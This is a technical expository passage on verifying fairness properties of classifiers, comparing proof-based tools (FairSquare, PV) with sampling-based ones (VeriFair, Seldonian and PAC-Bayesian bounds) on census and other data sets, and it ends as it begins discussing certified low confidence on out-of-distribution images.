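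*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) includes this kind of ignorance in the proof. It describes each input by an interval belief structure, a list of intervals with a range of probability for each. For example, a reading might lie between 0 and 1 with probability 0.3 to 0.5, and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 to 0.7. A copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one varies alone. An imprecise copula consists of a lower and an upper limit on that function. If two inputs each have probability 0.5 of being high, the probability that both are high is 0.25 if they are independent, but can be anything from 0 to 0.5 if nothing restricts their dependence.

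The method carries both descriptions through the network layer by layer. For every combination of input intervals, it computes the smallest and largest probability that the limits allow and uses interval arithmetic to bound the weighted sum. At the output, this gives distributionally robust bounds on the probability of a violation, which hold for every input distribution compatible with the description. The amount of computation still depends mainly on the number of inputs, because a sum of five inputs with ten intervals each already has 100,000 combinations.

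## Equal selection rates in an income or hiring classifier

A limit on unsafe advisories concerns a single probability. Demographic parity compares two: the rate at which a classifier gives a disadvantaged group the favourable decision, and the rate at which it gives an advantaged group the same decision. Write Y for the favourable decision, such as "hire" or "approve", and D and A for membership of the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. The requirement is

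Pr[Y | D] / Pr[Y | A] ≥ γ,

where the vertical bar means "among" and γ is the smallest acceptable ratio, usually 0.8. A classifier that hires 50% of advantaged applicants must then hire at least 40% of disadvantaged ones.

The 0.8 figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines interpret Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. The EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issue binding rules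 only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' disparate-impact framework is inconsistent with Title VII, and a rule that took effect on 31 July removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The law firm Ogletree reported that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines from January 2027. The rescission went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact because the statute itself imposes that liability.

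The formula and the legal rule compare different groups. The rule compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate, while Boetius and colleagues name one historically advantaged category in advance and treat everyone else as one disadvantaged group. Suppose the advantaged group's rate is 40%, and the rest consists of two equally large groups with rates of 50% and 20%. The merged rate is 35%, so the ratio is 0.875 and the classifier passes, even though the lowest group's rate is only two-fifths of the highest group's. To match the rule, a verifier would have to check every pair of groups in both directions.

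### Two ways to write the ratio

Verifiers work with the probabilities of plain events, so the first step is to remove the conditions. The rate among disadvantaged applicants is Pr[Y and D] / Pr[D], and the other rate has the same form. Dividing one fraction by the other gives

(Pr[Y and D] · Pr[A]) / (Pr[D] · Pr[Y and A]) ≥ γ.

These four probabilities are p₁, p₄, p₂ and p₃ in Boetius and colleagues' expression p₁p₄/(p₂p₃). If everyone belongs to one of the two groups, Pr[A] equals 1 − Pr[D], so three probabilities are enough.

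The other version starts by multiplying the original inequality by Pr[Y | A], which gives Pr[Y | D] − γ · Pr[Y | A] ≥ 0. The probability of "Y and D" is the average of 1(yes) · 1(disadvantaged). If the verifier knows the group shares, they are constants and can move inside the average:

E[1(yes) · (1(disadvantaged)/P(disadvantaged) − γ · 1(advantaged)/P(advantaged))] ≥ 0.

The constraint amounts to scoring each applicant and requiring that the average score not be negative. If the disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants, the advantaged group makes up 70%, and γ = 0.8, approving a disadvantaged applicant scores 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and approving an advantaged one scores −0.8/0.7, or about −1.14. A rejection scores zero. The average equals the disadvantaged group's approval rate minus 80% of the advantaged group's, so it also gives the margin in percentage points. The average is still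 defined when the classifier approves no advantaged applicants, whereas the ratio of the two rates would require dividing by zero.

The scores depend on each group's share of applicants. If 40% of applicants were disadvantaged instead of 30%, the score for approving one of them would have to be 2.5 instead of 3.33.

Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns people whose true outcome is positive, for example applicants who are qualified for the job. It changes only the conditioning event. With Q for "qualified", the requirement becomes

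Pr[Y | D and Q] / Pr[Y | A and Q] ≥ γ.

Each of the four probabilities now includes "and Q". In the single-average version, the score is multiplied by 1(qualified), and the shares become P(disadvantaged and qualified) and P(advantaged and qualified).

A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity. Suppose 30% of disadvantaged and 50% of advantaged applicants are qualified, and the classifier approves 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. The overall approval rates are 31% and 45%, a ratio of 0.69, so the classifier fails demographic parity at a threshold of 0.8. Among qualified applicants the ratio is 1, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Checking equal opportunity requires more information, because the population model must generate each applicant's qualification as well as the classifier's inputs.

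### FairSquare: filling a region with boxes

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) applied FairSquare, an early verifier for such ratios, to decision trees, support vector machines and small neural networks. FairSquare takes two programs, one that makes the decisions and a population model that generates applicants at random.

The population model for the small hiring program described earlier draws three independent numbers from Gaussian distributions for each applicant. Ethnicity has mean 0 and standard deviation 10, college rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and years of experience has mean 10 and standard deviation 5. About 16% of applicants have an ethnicity number above 10. The model uses an "if" statement to count them as members of the minority and add 5 to their college rank. Such statements can make the attributes depend on each other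 even though the random draws are independent.

FairSquare translates the two programs into a single logical formula. For the event "a non-minority applicant gets hired", the formula amounts to

ethnicity ≤ 10, and (rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5).

Each applicant is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate per random draw, and the formula describes a region of that space. The probability of the event is the region's volume, weighted by how likely each point is. This volume is awkward to compute because the region has a sloping side, where experience minus rank equals −5, whereas the probability of a box is a simple product.

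To find boxes, FairSquare uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula with arithmetic in it. The numbers it looks for are the limits of a box in which every point satisfies the original formula. It then looks for another box that doesn't overlap the first, and so on. Three boxes show how the total grows. (They extend to infinity in some directions, to keep the arithmetic short.)

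- Ethnicity up to 10, rank up to 5 and any experience: 0.841 × 0.023 = 0.019.
- Ethnicity up to 10, rank from 5 to 15 and experience above 10: 0.841 × 0.136 × 0.5 = 0.057.
- Ethnicity up to 10, rank from 15 to 20 and experience above 15: 0.841 × 0.150 × 0.159 = 0.020.

The program hires everyone in these boxes, so the probability is at least 0.096. The true value is about 0.156, and more boxes would cover the rest of the region. For an upper bound, FairSquare fills the opposite region with boxes and subtracts their total from 1. Both bounds converge to the exact probability. Albarghouthi and colleagues contrast this with random sampling, which most tools for probabilistic programs use. Sampling also converges, but it does not guarantee a limit on the error of an answer.

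FairSquare stops as soon as its bounds show whether the ratio meets the threshold. Albarghouthi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 for the hiring program, and FairSquare proved that the program violates it. They then tried a repair that multiplies years of experience by five before subtracting the college rank, so that college rank matters much less. FairSquare proved that the repaired program meets the threshold.

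The repair also made the program far less selective, because the cut-off of −5 stayed the same. The repaired program hires about 87% of non-minority applicants, up from 19%, and 82% of minority applicants. If the employer raised the cut-off until the non-minority rate was 19% again, the ratio would fall to about 0.72, below even the four-fifths threshold. Demographic parity does not limit how many people a program selects, and it is easier to satisfy when the program selects nearly everyone. An employer with a fixed number of jobs would need to add that number as a separate constraint.

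### Carrying bounds through the ratio

Boetius and colleagues' verifier, PV, also fills regions with boxes, but it replaces the SMT solver with bound propagation, which takes less compute. It runs ProbabilityBounds, the box-splitting algorithm from the collision-avoidance experiments, on each of the four probabilities in parallel. After each round, PV uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for the ratio from the current bounds. The classifier satisfies the requirement if the whole range is at or above γ and violates it if the whole range is below γ. Otherwise, ProbabilityBounds keeps splitting.

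Suppose that after some rounds the disadvantaged group's selection rate lies in [0.40, 0.44] and the advantaged group's rate lies in [0.50, 0.54]. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then at least 0.40/0.54 = 0.741 and at most 0.44/0.50 = 0.880. This range contains the required minimum of 0.8, so the check is inconclusive. More splitting narrows the rates to [0.42, 0.43] and [0.505, 0.515]. The ratio now lies between 0.42/0.515 = 0.816 and 0.43/0.505 = 0.851, entirely above 0.8, which proves the requirement.

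The single-average version leads to the same verdicts here. Its value lies in [−0.032, 0.040] at first and in [0.008, 0.026] after the refinement, so the result is conclusive only after the refinement.

PV works with the four joint probabilities instead of the rates, but this makes little difference when group membership is one of the inputs. A single split on that input separates the groups, so PV soon computes their shares exactly, and only the two probabilities that involve the network remain uncertain. If the shares are 0.3 and 0.7, the refined rates above correspond to p₁ in [0.126, 0.129] and p₃ in [0.3535, 0.3605], and the range for the ratio is the same.

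Classifiers that select few people need narrower bounds, so they take more work to verify. In the example, intervals 0.01 wide were enough. For a classifier that selects about 4% of one group and 5% of the other, intervals of the same width, such as [0.035, 0.045] and [0.045, 0.055], allow any ratio from 0.64 to 1.00. At the start, when the lower bound on p₃ is still zero, the ratio has no upper limit, so PV cannot yet refute the requirement.

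PV also cuts data about people differently from sensor readings. It divides a whole-number input such as age between two integers. It splits a category such as occupation into one box for a single occupation and another for all the rest. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remainder is too improbable to matter.

Boetius and colleagues test whether an applicant is in the disadvantaged group with −xₐ ≥ 0, where xₐ is 1 for advantaged applicants and 0 for others. The quantity −xₐ is therefore exactly zero for every disadvantaged applicant, which violates the convergence theorem's condition about exact zeros. Testing ½ − xₐ ≥ 0 instead picks out the same people and avoids the problem.

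### Results on census data

The comparison between PV and FairSquare used the benchmark on which FairSquare's developers had evaluated their tool. The benchmark derives from Adult, a census data set long used in fairness research. The 18 problems from the comparison of splitting rules combine three networks, two fairness requirements concerning sex, and three population models. One population model treats the inputs as independent. The other two are Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution by making each variable's probabilities depend on a few other variables.

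Within the 15-minute limit, PV solved four more of these problems than FairSquare. On the problems both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare 44 seconds. The slowest of these took PV 17 seconds and FairSquare almost 11 minutes. Both tools ran on the same computer, so the difference comes from the methods and their implementations. However, the networks have only two or three inputs and a single hidden layer of one or two neurons, far smaller than those an employer or a bank would probably use.

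Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from ACSIncome, a newer data set also from the US census. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the requirement is demographic parity between the sexes. The first of the benchmark's eight versions gives the classifier only the person's sex, and each later version adds one variable, such as age, education or weekly working hours. Each version has its own neural network with ten hidden neurons. The population model is a Bayesian network fitted to the data with all eight variables.

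MiniACSIncome tests verifiers more than it tests fairness, since a high predicted income is not in itself a benefit. Even a perfectly accurate predictor can fail demographic parity if men and women in the data earn more than $50,000 at different rates.

Because all the variables are discrete, an alternative to PV is to run the network on every possible combination of values and add up the probabilities. Boetius and colleagues used this enumeration as a baseline. The first version has two combinations, the fourth has 38,000 and the eighth has 2.4 billion. Enumeration was faster for up to three variables, when the computer could evaluate every combination in one batch. With more variables, PV was faster because it can settle all the combinations in a box at once if the network makes the same decision for each. PV solved each version with up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes, but it exceeded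 the one-hour limit on the version with eight.

Network size affected PV's running time much less than the number of inputs did. For the four-variable version, Boetius and colleagues also trained networks with a single layer of up to 10,000 neurons, and others with up to ten layers of ten neurons. The running time hardly changed. They had not expected this, because a larger network can have a more complicated boundary between "yes" and "no", which requires more boxes. But the larger networks were no better at predicting income from these four variables, so they may not have learned more complicated boundaries. The inputs also have only 38,000 possible combinations, so PV can never need more than 38,000 final boxes, however complicated the network is. Continuous inputs have no such limit, so the result may not hold for large networks that use them.

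### What if the population model is wrong?

If the population model is wrong, a sound verifier can prove a result that holds for the model but not for the real applicants. Albarghouthi and colleagues acknowledge that a program for allocating mortgages might be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another.

An error of one place in an average college rank can change whether the hiring program passes the four-fifths threshold. With the example's five-place gap in college rank, the original program has a ratio of about 0.48. With a two-place gap the ratio would be about 0.76, and the program would still fail. With a one-place gap it would be about 0.88, and the program would pass.

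A proof of equal selection rates can be uninformative if the population model assumes independence. Suppose a classifier does not use sex as an input, and the model treats sex as independent of every other attribute. Men and women then have the same distribution of inputs, so their selection rates are equal whatever the classifier does with those inputs. A verifier will therefore certify perfect parity for any classifier that ignores sex.

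One reply is that every way of measuring selection rates relies on some population. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that a fairness check on a data set also depends on whether the data represent the people who will apply. A population model at least makes the assumptions explicit, so others can examine and dispute them. They propose that a government agency publish the model, which would also prevent an employer from choosing a convenient one. The published model could still be inaccurate for a particular employer, whose applicants may differ from the population it describes.

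Albarghouthi and colleagues note that FairSquare's boxes can serve as a certificate, because an outside party can check that each box lies in the right region and recompute its volume without trusting the tool. PV's boxes would also let a critic substitute a different population model. If PV has proved that the network outputs "yes" everywhere in a box, that remains true for any population, so the critic can keep the boxes, recompute only their probabilities and get new bounds on the ratio. These bounds are valid but may be wider, because the new population may put more people in boxes that PV left undecided.

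Other methods need less precise knowledge of the population. Sampling tools such as VeriFair only need to draw applicants from it, and distributionally robust guarantees cover a whole set of populations. But the samples or the set still have to represent the people who apply.

### Combinations of features that cannot occur

A population model can also go wrong by including people who cannot exist. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, study logical constraints such as "only an employed person can be on maternity leave". They call an individual decision fair if it has an explanation that uses no protected feature, and show that ignoring constraints can make a fair decision look unfair, or the reverse. Two of their examples show that the same errors can affect group rates.

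In one example, a program offers a free training course to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Anyone on maternity leave is employed, so the second condition never changes the outcome. Suppose the applicants are parents of newborns, 10% of each sex are out of work, and 25% of the women are on maternity leave. The program offers the course to 10% of men and 10% of women, a ratio of 1. But a population model that treats employment and leave as independent gives women a rate of 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. The computed ratio is then 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, so a verifier would wrongly report a violation.

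The opposite error occurs with an adoption agency that considers whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. If any two of these facts are true, the third must be too, so the agency approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple, and the ratio between the two groups' approval rates is zero. Suppose a population model treats the three facts as independent and gives each parent a 0.7 chance of matching the child. Under this model, the agency approves mixed-race couples at a rate of 0.7² = 0.49, even though parents of different races cannot both match the child, and same-race couples at a rate of 0.49 + 0.3² = 0.58. The apparent ratio is 0.84, so a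 sound verifier would certify that the agency meets the four-fifths threshold.

PV can exclude impossible combinations. When the constraints are linear inequalities, Boetius and colleagues restrict the input space by computing the probability that an event occurs and the constraint holds, then dividing it by the probability that the constraint holds. This gives the correct ratio of zero in the adoption example, but an incorrect ratio in the training example. Excluding the women who are both on leave and out of work leaves 97.5% of the original women, including the 7.5% who are eligible, so the rate is 7.7%. The ratio is 0.77, still below 0.8, because the exclusion also lowers the share of women who are out of work from 10% to 7.7%. Getting the right answer also requires a model that gives the possible combinations their correct probabilities.

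## Checking fairness from a finite sample

FairSquare and PV prove facts about selection rates by reasoning about a classifier's internals, which becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A verifier can instead draw random applicants from the population model, run the classifier on each and count the favourable decisions. This treats the classifier as a black box, and the running time depends only on how long each run takes and how many runs are needed. However, an unlucky sample can give a wrong answer, so the verifier's certificates are only probably sound. The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable probability of error.

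### How many samples are enough

Suppose the true selection rate in a group is μ. The verifier draws n applicants from the group independently and finds that a share μ̂ of them get the favourable decision. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how likely the two numbers are to be far apart:

Pr[|μ̂ − μ| > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below δ, the exponent must satisfy 2nε² ≥ ln(2/δ), so the sample size must be

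n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a one-in-ten-billion risk of error (δ = 10⁻¹⁰), ln(2/δ) is about 23.7. Dividing by 0.0002 gives about 119,000 applicants. The formula does not depend on the classifier, so the number is the same for a decision tree with four nodes and a network with a billion weights.

Narrowing the margin increases the required sample size much faster than raising the confidence level does. Accepting a 5% risk of error would reduce the sample only to about 18,400, while halving the margin to 0.005 would increase it to about 474,000.

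Demographic parity involves two rates, and either estimate could be wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the two chances (the union bound), so the verifier gives each rate half of δ. This raises the required sample to about 122,000 applicants per group. Blohm (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* that the same rule applies when someone reuses a sample to test further requirements. Because δ is so small, dividing it further increases the sample only modestly. Ten groups, each with a tenth of δ, need about 130,000 applicants per group.

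Blohm also explains why ruling out a rare event takes far fewer samples than estimating a rate. If an event has probability 0.01 or more, the chance that it appears in none of n samples is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 10⁻¹⁰ after about 2,300 samples. Selection rates are usually well above zero, so this shortcut does not work for fairness checks.

### Why the verifier cannot stop whenever it likes

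The margin of error needed to check a classifier depends on its true ratio of selection rates, which isn't known in advance. If the threshold is 0.8, rough estimates are enough when the true ratio is 1.0, but a ratio of 0.81 requires very precise ones. An obvious procedure is to compute the Hoeffding margin after every applicant and stop as soon as the estimate is clearly on one side of the threshold.

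Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this procedure, because it assumes that n was fixed beforehand. Each check can be wrong with probability up to δ, and the verifier acts on the first check that looks conclusive, so after two checks the risk may be as high as 2δ. If the checks go on forever, the margin is certain to fail at some point, because for a fixed δ it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the error of a running average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. If the true rate is just below the threshold, an upward error of this size can produce a false certificate.

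Fixing n in advance avoids the problem, but the result may be inconclusive, and drawing another sample to try again brings the problem back. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, instead use an adaptive inequality, whose margin remains valid when the data determine the stopping time:

ε(δ, n) = √( [0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)] / n ).

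The first term in the brackets accounts for the repeated checks. It grows slowly, from 2.7 at ten thousand samples to 3.0 at a million. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a margin of 0.01 now takes about 175,000 samples instead of 119,000, but the verifier can check after every sample. An easy case, where a margin of 0.05 is enough, takes only about 7,000.

### VeriFair

VeriFair, the tool that Bastani and colleagues built on this inequality, accepts any specification written in a small language. The basic elements are constants and averages of yes-or-no outcomes, such as the selection rate in a group. The user can add, negate, multiply and invert these, require that the result be at least zero, and join several such requirements with "and", "or" and "not". Demographic parity becomes

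μ_min · μ_maj⁻¹ − γ ≥ 0,

where μ_min and μ_maj are the minority and majority selection rates. To protect several minority groups, the user writes one such inequality for each and joins them with "and".

After each new sample, VeriFair updates the estimated selection rates, computes their margins of error from the adaptive inequality and uses these to compute a margin for each step of the formula. Suppose the estimated rates are 0.45 for the minority and 0.50 for the majority, each with a margin of 0.01. The inverse of the majority rate is 2, with a margin of 0.01/(0.50 × 0.49), or about 0.041. Multiplying by the minority rate gives a ratio of 0.90 with a margin of 0.039. The ratio is therefore at least 0.861, so VeriFair would stop and certify the classifier if the threshold were 0.85, but would keep sampling if it were 0.87. VeriFair finishes with probability 1 unless the true ratio equals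 the threshold exactly or the majority's selection rate is zero.

Bastani and colleagues compared VeriFair with FairSquare on FairSquare's benchmark of 39 decision trees, support vector machines and tiny neural networks, with a threshold of 0.85 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFair solved every problem within 200 seconds and was faster on 30 of them. FairSquare exceeded the 15-minute limit on four problems, and the two tools gave the same answer on the other 35.

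FairSquare was faster than VeriFair mainly on small problems with independent inputs. The gap was largest on a decision tree with 14 nodes, where FairSquare took 4 seconds and VeriFair took 120 seconds and 1.8 million draws. However, VeriFair spent much of its time running slow Python code. When Bastani and colleagues rewrote that problem in C++, VeriFair took 0.4 seconds.

VeriFair's larger test used a recurrent network, which FairSquare cannot analyse because the network processes its input in a loop. The network classifies sketches, recorded as sequences of pen strokes, by whether they show a dog. The population model consisted of two more neural networks, one trained to produce dog sketches like those drawn by people in the United States and the other like those drawn by people elsewhere. The classifier and the population model had about 16 million parameters in total, while the largest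 network in FairSquare's benchmark had 37. The equal opportunity requirement was that the classifier recognise dog sketches from outside the United States at no less than 85% of the rate for American ones. VeriFair finished after 14,000 samples and 5 minutes with δ = 10⁻⁵, and after 28,000 samples and about 10 minutes with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The network failed the requirement, as the true ratio was about 0.59.

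### Close calls and small groups

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this by moving the threshold for the sketch classifier towards its true ratio, with δ = 10⁻⁵. At a threshold of 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, about a thousand times as long as at 0.85. At 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours. Proof-based verifiers also slow down when the true value is close to the threshold.

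In an older method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the data also determine when sampling stops. The test distinguishes a rate of at most d₀ from a rate of at least d₁, where d₁ must be larger than d₀. A user who doesn't care about the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 can use it to avoid collecting the many samples needed to tell them apart, but it cannot test a single exact threshold.

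Small groups are also harder to check, because VeriFair samples from a group by drawing applicants from the whole population and discarding those who don't belong. It kept about 21% of its draws on the FairSquare benchmark, which is workable. If a group made up 0.1% of the population, collecting 122,000 of its members would take 122 million draws. Checking equal opportunity would take even more draws, because the verifier would also discard unqualified members.

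The verifier can avoid this waste by fixing the group, provided the population model picks the group first and generates everything else afterwards. The sketch experiment similarly used a separate generator for each group. Bastani and colleagues also suggest importance sampling, which draws from an altered population where the group is common and weights each result to correct for the change.

VeriFair can run on real applicants as they arrive, without a population model, but an employer cannot produce more of them on demand, which limits the precision of the result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 applicants from a group are enough to estimate its selection rate to within about 4 percentage points with a 5% risk of error, or to within about 11 points with a risk of 10⁻¹⁰.

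### Training with the test built in

A developer whose classifier fails the test will probably adjust it and test again. If the data stay the same, this is another form of repeated checking, and eventually a classifier may pass by luck. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the test part of the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. Let D be the training data, a(D) the model that the algorithm a produces from them, and g a measure of unfairness that is positive when the model is unacceptable. The algorithm must satisfy

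Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of training data.

The algorithm divides its data into two parts. It uses the first part to choose one candidate model that should be accurate and likely to pass the test. It then uses the second part, which played no role in that choice, to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

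The statistical tool used in the test greatly affects how small the measured gap must be for a model to pass. Suppose the gap between men's and women's selection rates must not exceed 5 percentage points, the second part of the data contains 4,000 people of each sex, and both rates are near one half. At a 5% risk of error, Hoeffding's inequality leaves an uncertainty of 4.7 points in the gap, so a model passes only if its measured gap is below 0.3 points. Student's t-test leaves an uncertainty of about 2.2 points, so a model with a measured gap of 2.8 points passes. But the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

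The main fairness experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict their grade averages over their first three semesters at university from nine entrance exam scores. UMass researchers note that a university could use such predictions to filter applications. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of regression kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

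Thomas and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. They imposed five fairness requirements in turn, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and repeated the training 250 times with different amounts of data. The permitted failure rate was 5%. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five requirements. They lost little accuracy, but with little data they often returned no classifier. The two competing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but each violated at least one requirement.

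Returning no model counts as acceptable behaviour, so the guarantee is weaker when data are scarce and the algorithm often returns nothing. If an algorithm returns a model in only one run out of ten, half of those models could be unfair without exceeding the 5% limit. A user who receives a model therefore cannot conclude that it is fair with 95% probability.

### Certifying a model on its own training data

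Setting data aside for a test leaves less for training. PAC-Bayesian bounds cover all the models that training could have produced, so the same data can be used for both training and testing. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds to gaps between two groups, including the gap in selection rates.

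The bound concerns an average over classifiers as well as over people. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution π over many simple classifiers, called the prior. Training then shifts the weight towards better ones and produces a new distribution ρ, the posterior. For each applicant, the system draws a classifier at random from ρ and uses its decision. Let r be a group's true rejection rate under this procedure and r̂ the rate among the m members of the group in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible ρ satisfies

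kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

Here kl measures how far apart the two rates are and is at least 2(r̂ − r)². KL measures how far training has moved ρ from π to fit the data, and a larger KL gives a wider margin on r. For a group of 10,000 and δ = 0.0125, the margin is at most 2.2 percentage points if ρ has not moved, and at most 4.5 points if KL is 30.

The formula gives an upper and a lower limit for each group's rate. To bound the gap between the two rates, Bastian and colleagues subtract each group's lower limit from the other group's upper limit and take the larger result.

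A small gap in these averages can hide extreme unfairness. Bastian and colleagues describe two equally likely classifiers. In effect, one rejects everyone in group a and accepts everyone in group b, and the other does the opposite. The average rejection rate is one half in both groups, so the gap is zero. That may be acceptable if the system draws a new classifier for each applicant, but if it draws one and keeps it, everyone in one group is rejected.

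They therefore extended the bound to a single fixed classifier that takes a weighted majority vote. Let R be the vote's rejection rate and G the average rejection rate of the random classifiers. Let u be the average share of random classifiers that reject an applicant when the vote rejects, and v the share that reject when the vote accepts. Then G = uR + v(1 − R), which rearranges to

R = (G − v) / (u − v).

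For example, if G = 0.25, u = 0.85 and v = 0.10, the vote rejects 20% of applicants. The voters' weights limit how large or small u and v can be, so bounds on G give bounds on R.

Bastian and colleagues tested the method on four public data sets, with voters that each compare one feature with a threshold. The table shows the results for the fixed majority vote, averaged over five runs. Each gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points.

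| Data set and groups | People | Gap on test data | Guaranteed maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 48,842 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Adult (income), race | 48,842 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), sex | 5,278 | 14.9 | 24.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 5,278 | 17.0 | 27.1 |
| German credit, sex | 1,000 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| German credit, age | 1,000 | 3.9 | 19.2 |
| MEPS (medical visits), sex | 15,839 | 4.5 | 39.8 |
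| MEPS (medical visits), race | 15,839 | 6.3 | 38.9 |

Bastian and colleagues call their bounds tight except for the majority vote on MEPS, which has the most features. This is fair for the Adult results, but for a German credit classifier with a measured gap of 4 points, the bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 19. That classifier was also wrong 29.4% of the time, barely better than the 30% error rate from calling everyone a good risk. A bound on the difference also doesn't establish that a classifier meets the four-fifths rule, which concerns the ratio of selection rates. Rates of 5% and 9% differ by only 4 points, but their ratio is 0.56.

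### Is a one-in-ten-billion risk as good as a proof?

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, because it never gives a wrong answer. They argue that the difference hardly matters at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and compare that risk with the chance of winning the Powerball lottery, about 3 in a billion. By those figures, winning is thirty times as likely as an error, not three times as they state. They also ran VeriFair ten times on the whole benchmark, and every answer was correct. Boetius and colleagues, however, want certainty for high-risk uses.

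Bastani and colleagues have the better argument about the size of δ. No population model is accurate to one part in ten billion, so an error in the model is a far greater risk than an unlucky sample. Proofs also depend on software, and PV does not control for rounding errors. A tiny δ also stops a dishonest developer from repeating the test with new random numbers until the classifier passes. At δ = 0.05 an unfair classifier might pass after about twenty attempts, whereas at 10⁻¹⁰ it could take ten billion.

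A proof has other advantages over a sampled certificate, however small δ is. Outsiders can check the proof's boxes themselves and reuse them for another population. To rely on a sampled certificate, they must either trust that the samples were random and independent or run the sampling again. But a new run only requires querying the classifier, so a regulator could do it without seeing a company's weights.

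The classifier's size often determines whether to use proof or sampling. For the tiny networks in FairSquare's benchmark, PV usually finds a proof within seconds, so there is little reason to accept the risk of error that comes with sampling. For the sketch classifier, none of the proof-based fairness tools described so far is a practical alternative to sampling.

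## Low confidence on unfamiliar images under unknown noise

An image classifier divides a total probability of one among its labels, even when the image fits none of them. A network trained only on the ten digits, for example, assigns all of its probability to digits when given the letter H. The letter is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a kind of input the model never learned to label. A common safeguard is to reject any image whose highest label probability falls below a threshold. This works only if the highest probability is low for unfamiliar images and stays low when noise changes the pixels slightly.

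Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 that had been trained to be unsure about other images. It gave low confidence to a photograph of a chimpanzee, but changing each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it overconfident.

Let x be the unfamiliar image, ω the noise added to it and y the resulting logits. Berrada and colleagues require that

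E[softmax(y)ᵢ] ≤ p_max for every label i and every noise distribution in a set P_noise.

The average is over the noise and any randomness in the network, so individual answers can be overconfident even when the average is low.

### Noise known only by its range and its tails

P_noise contains every noise distribution that fits what an engineer knows. If the engineer knows only that a camera's noise stays between −ε and ε, for instance, it might be spread evenly over that range, jump between the two ends or be zero on most days. Berrada and colleagues describe the noise ωᵢ on each pixel by two conditions. It lies between −ε and ε, and

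E[exp(tωᵢ)] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every number t.

Noise that meets the second condition is called sub-Gaussian. The two sides are equal for a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the condition makes large values about as rare as they would be under that Gaussian. It also implies that the noise has mean zero. The proof also assumes that the noise on different pixels is independent and identically distributed.

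Independence between pixel errors makes a large difference in high dimension. For example, a neuron might add up all 784 pixels of a digit image, with ε = 0.04 and σ = 0.1 as in the experiment. In the worst case, every pixel is off by 0.04 in the same direction, and the sum shifts by 31.4. Under independent noise, most of the errors cancel, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits the probability of a shift above 10 to exp(−10²/(2 · 784 · 0.1²)), or about 0.17%.

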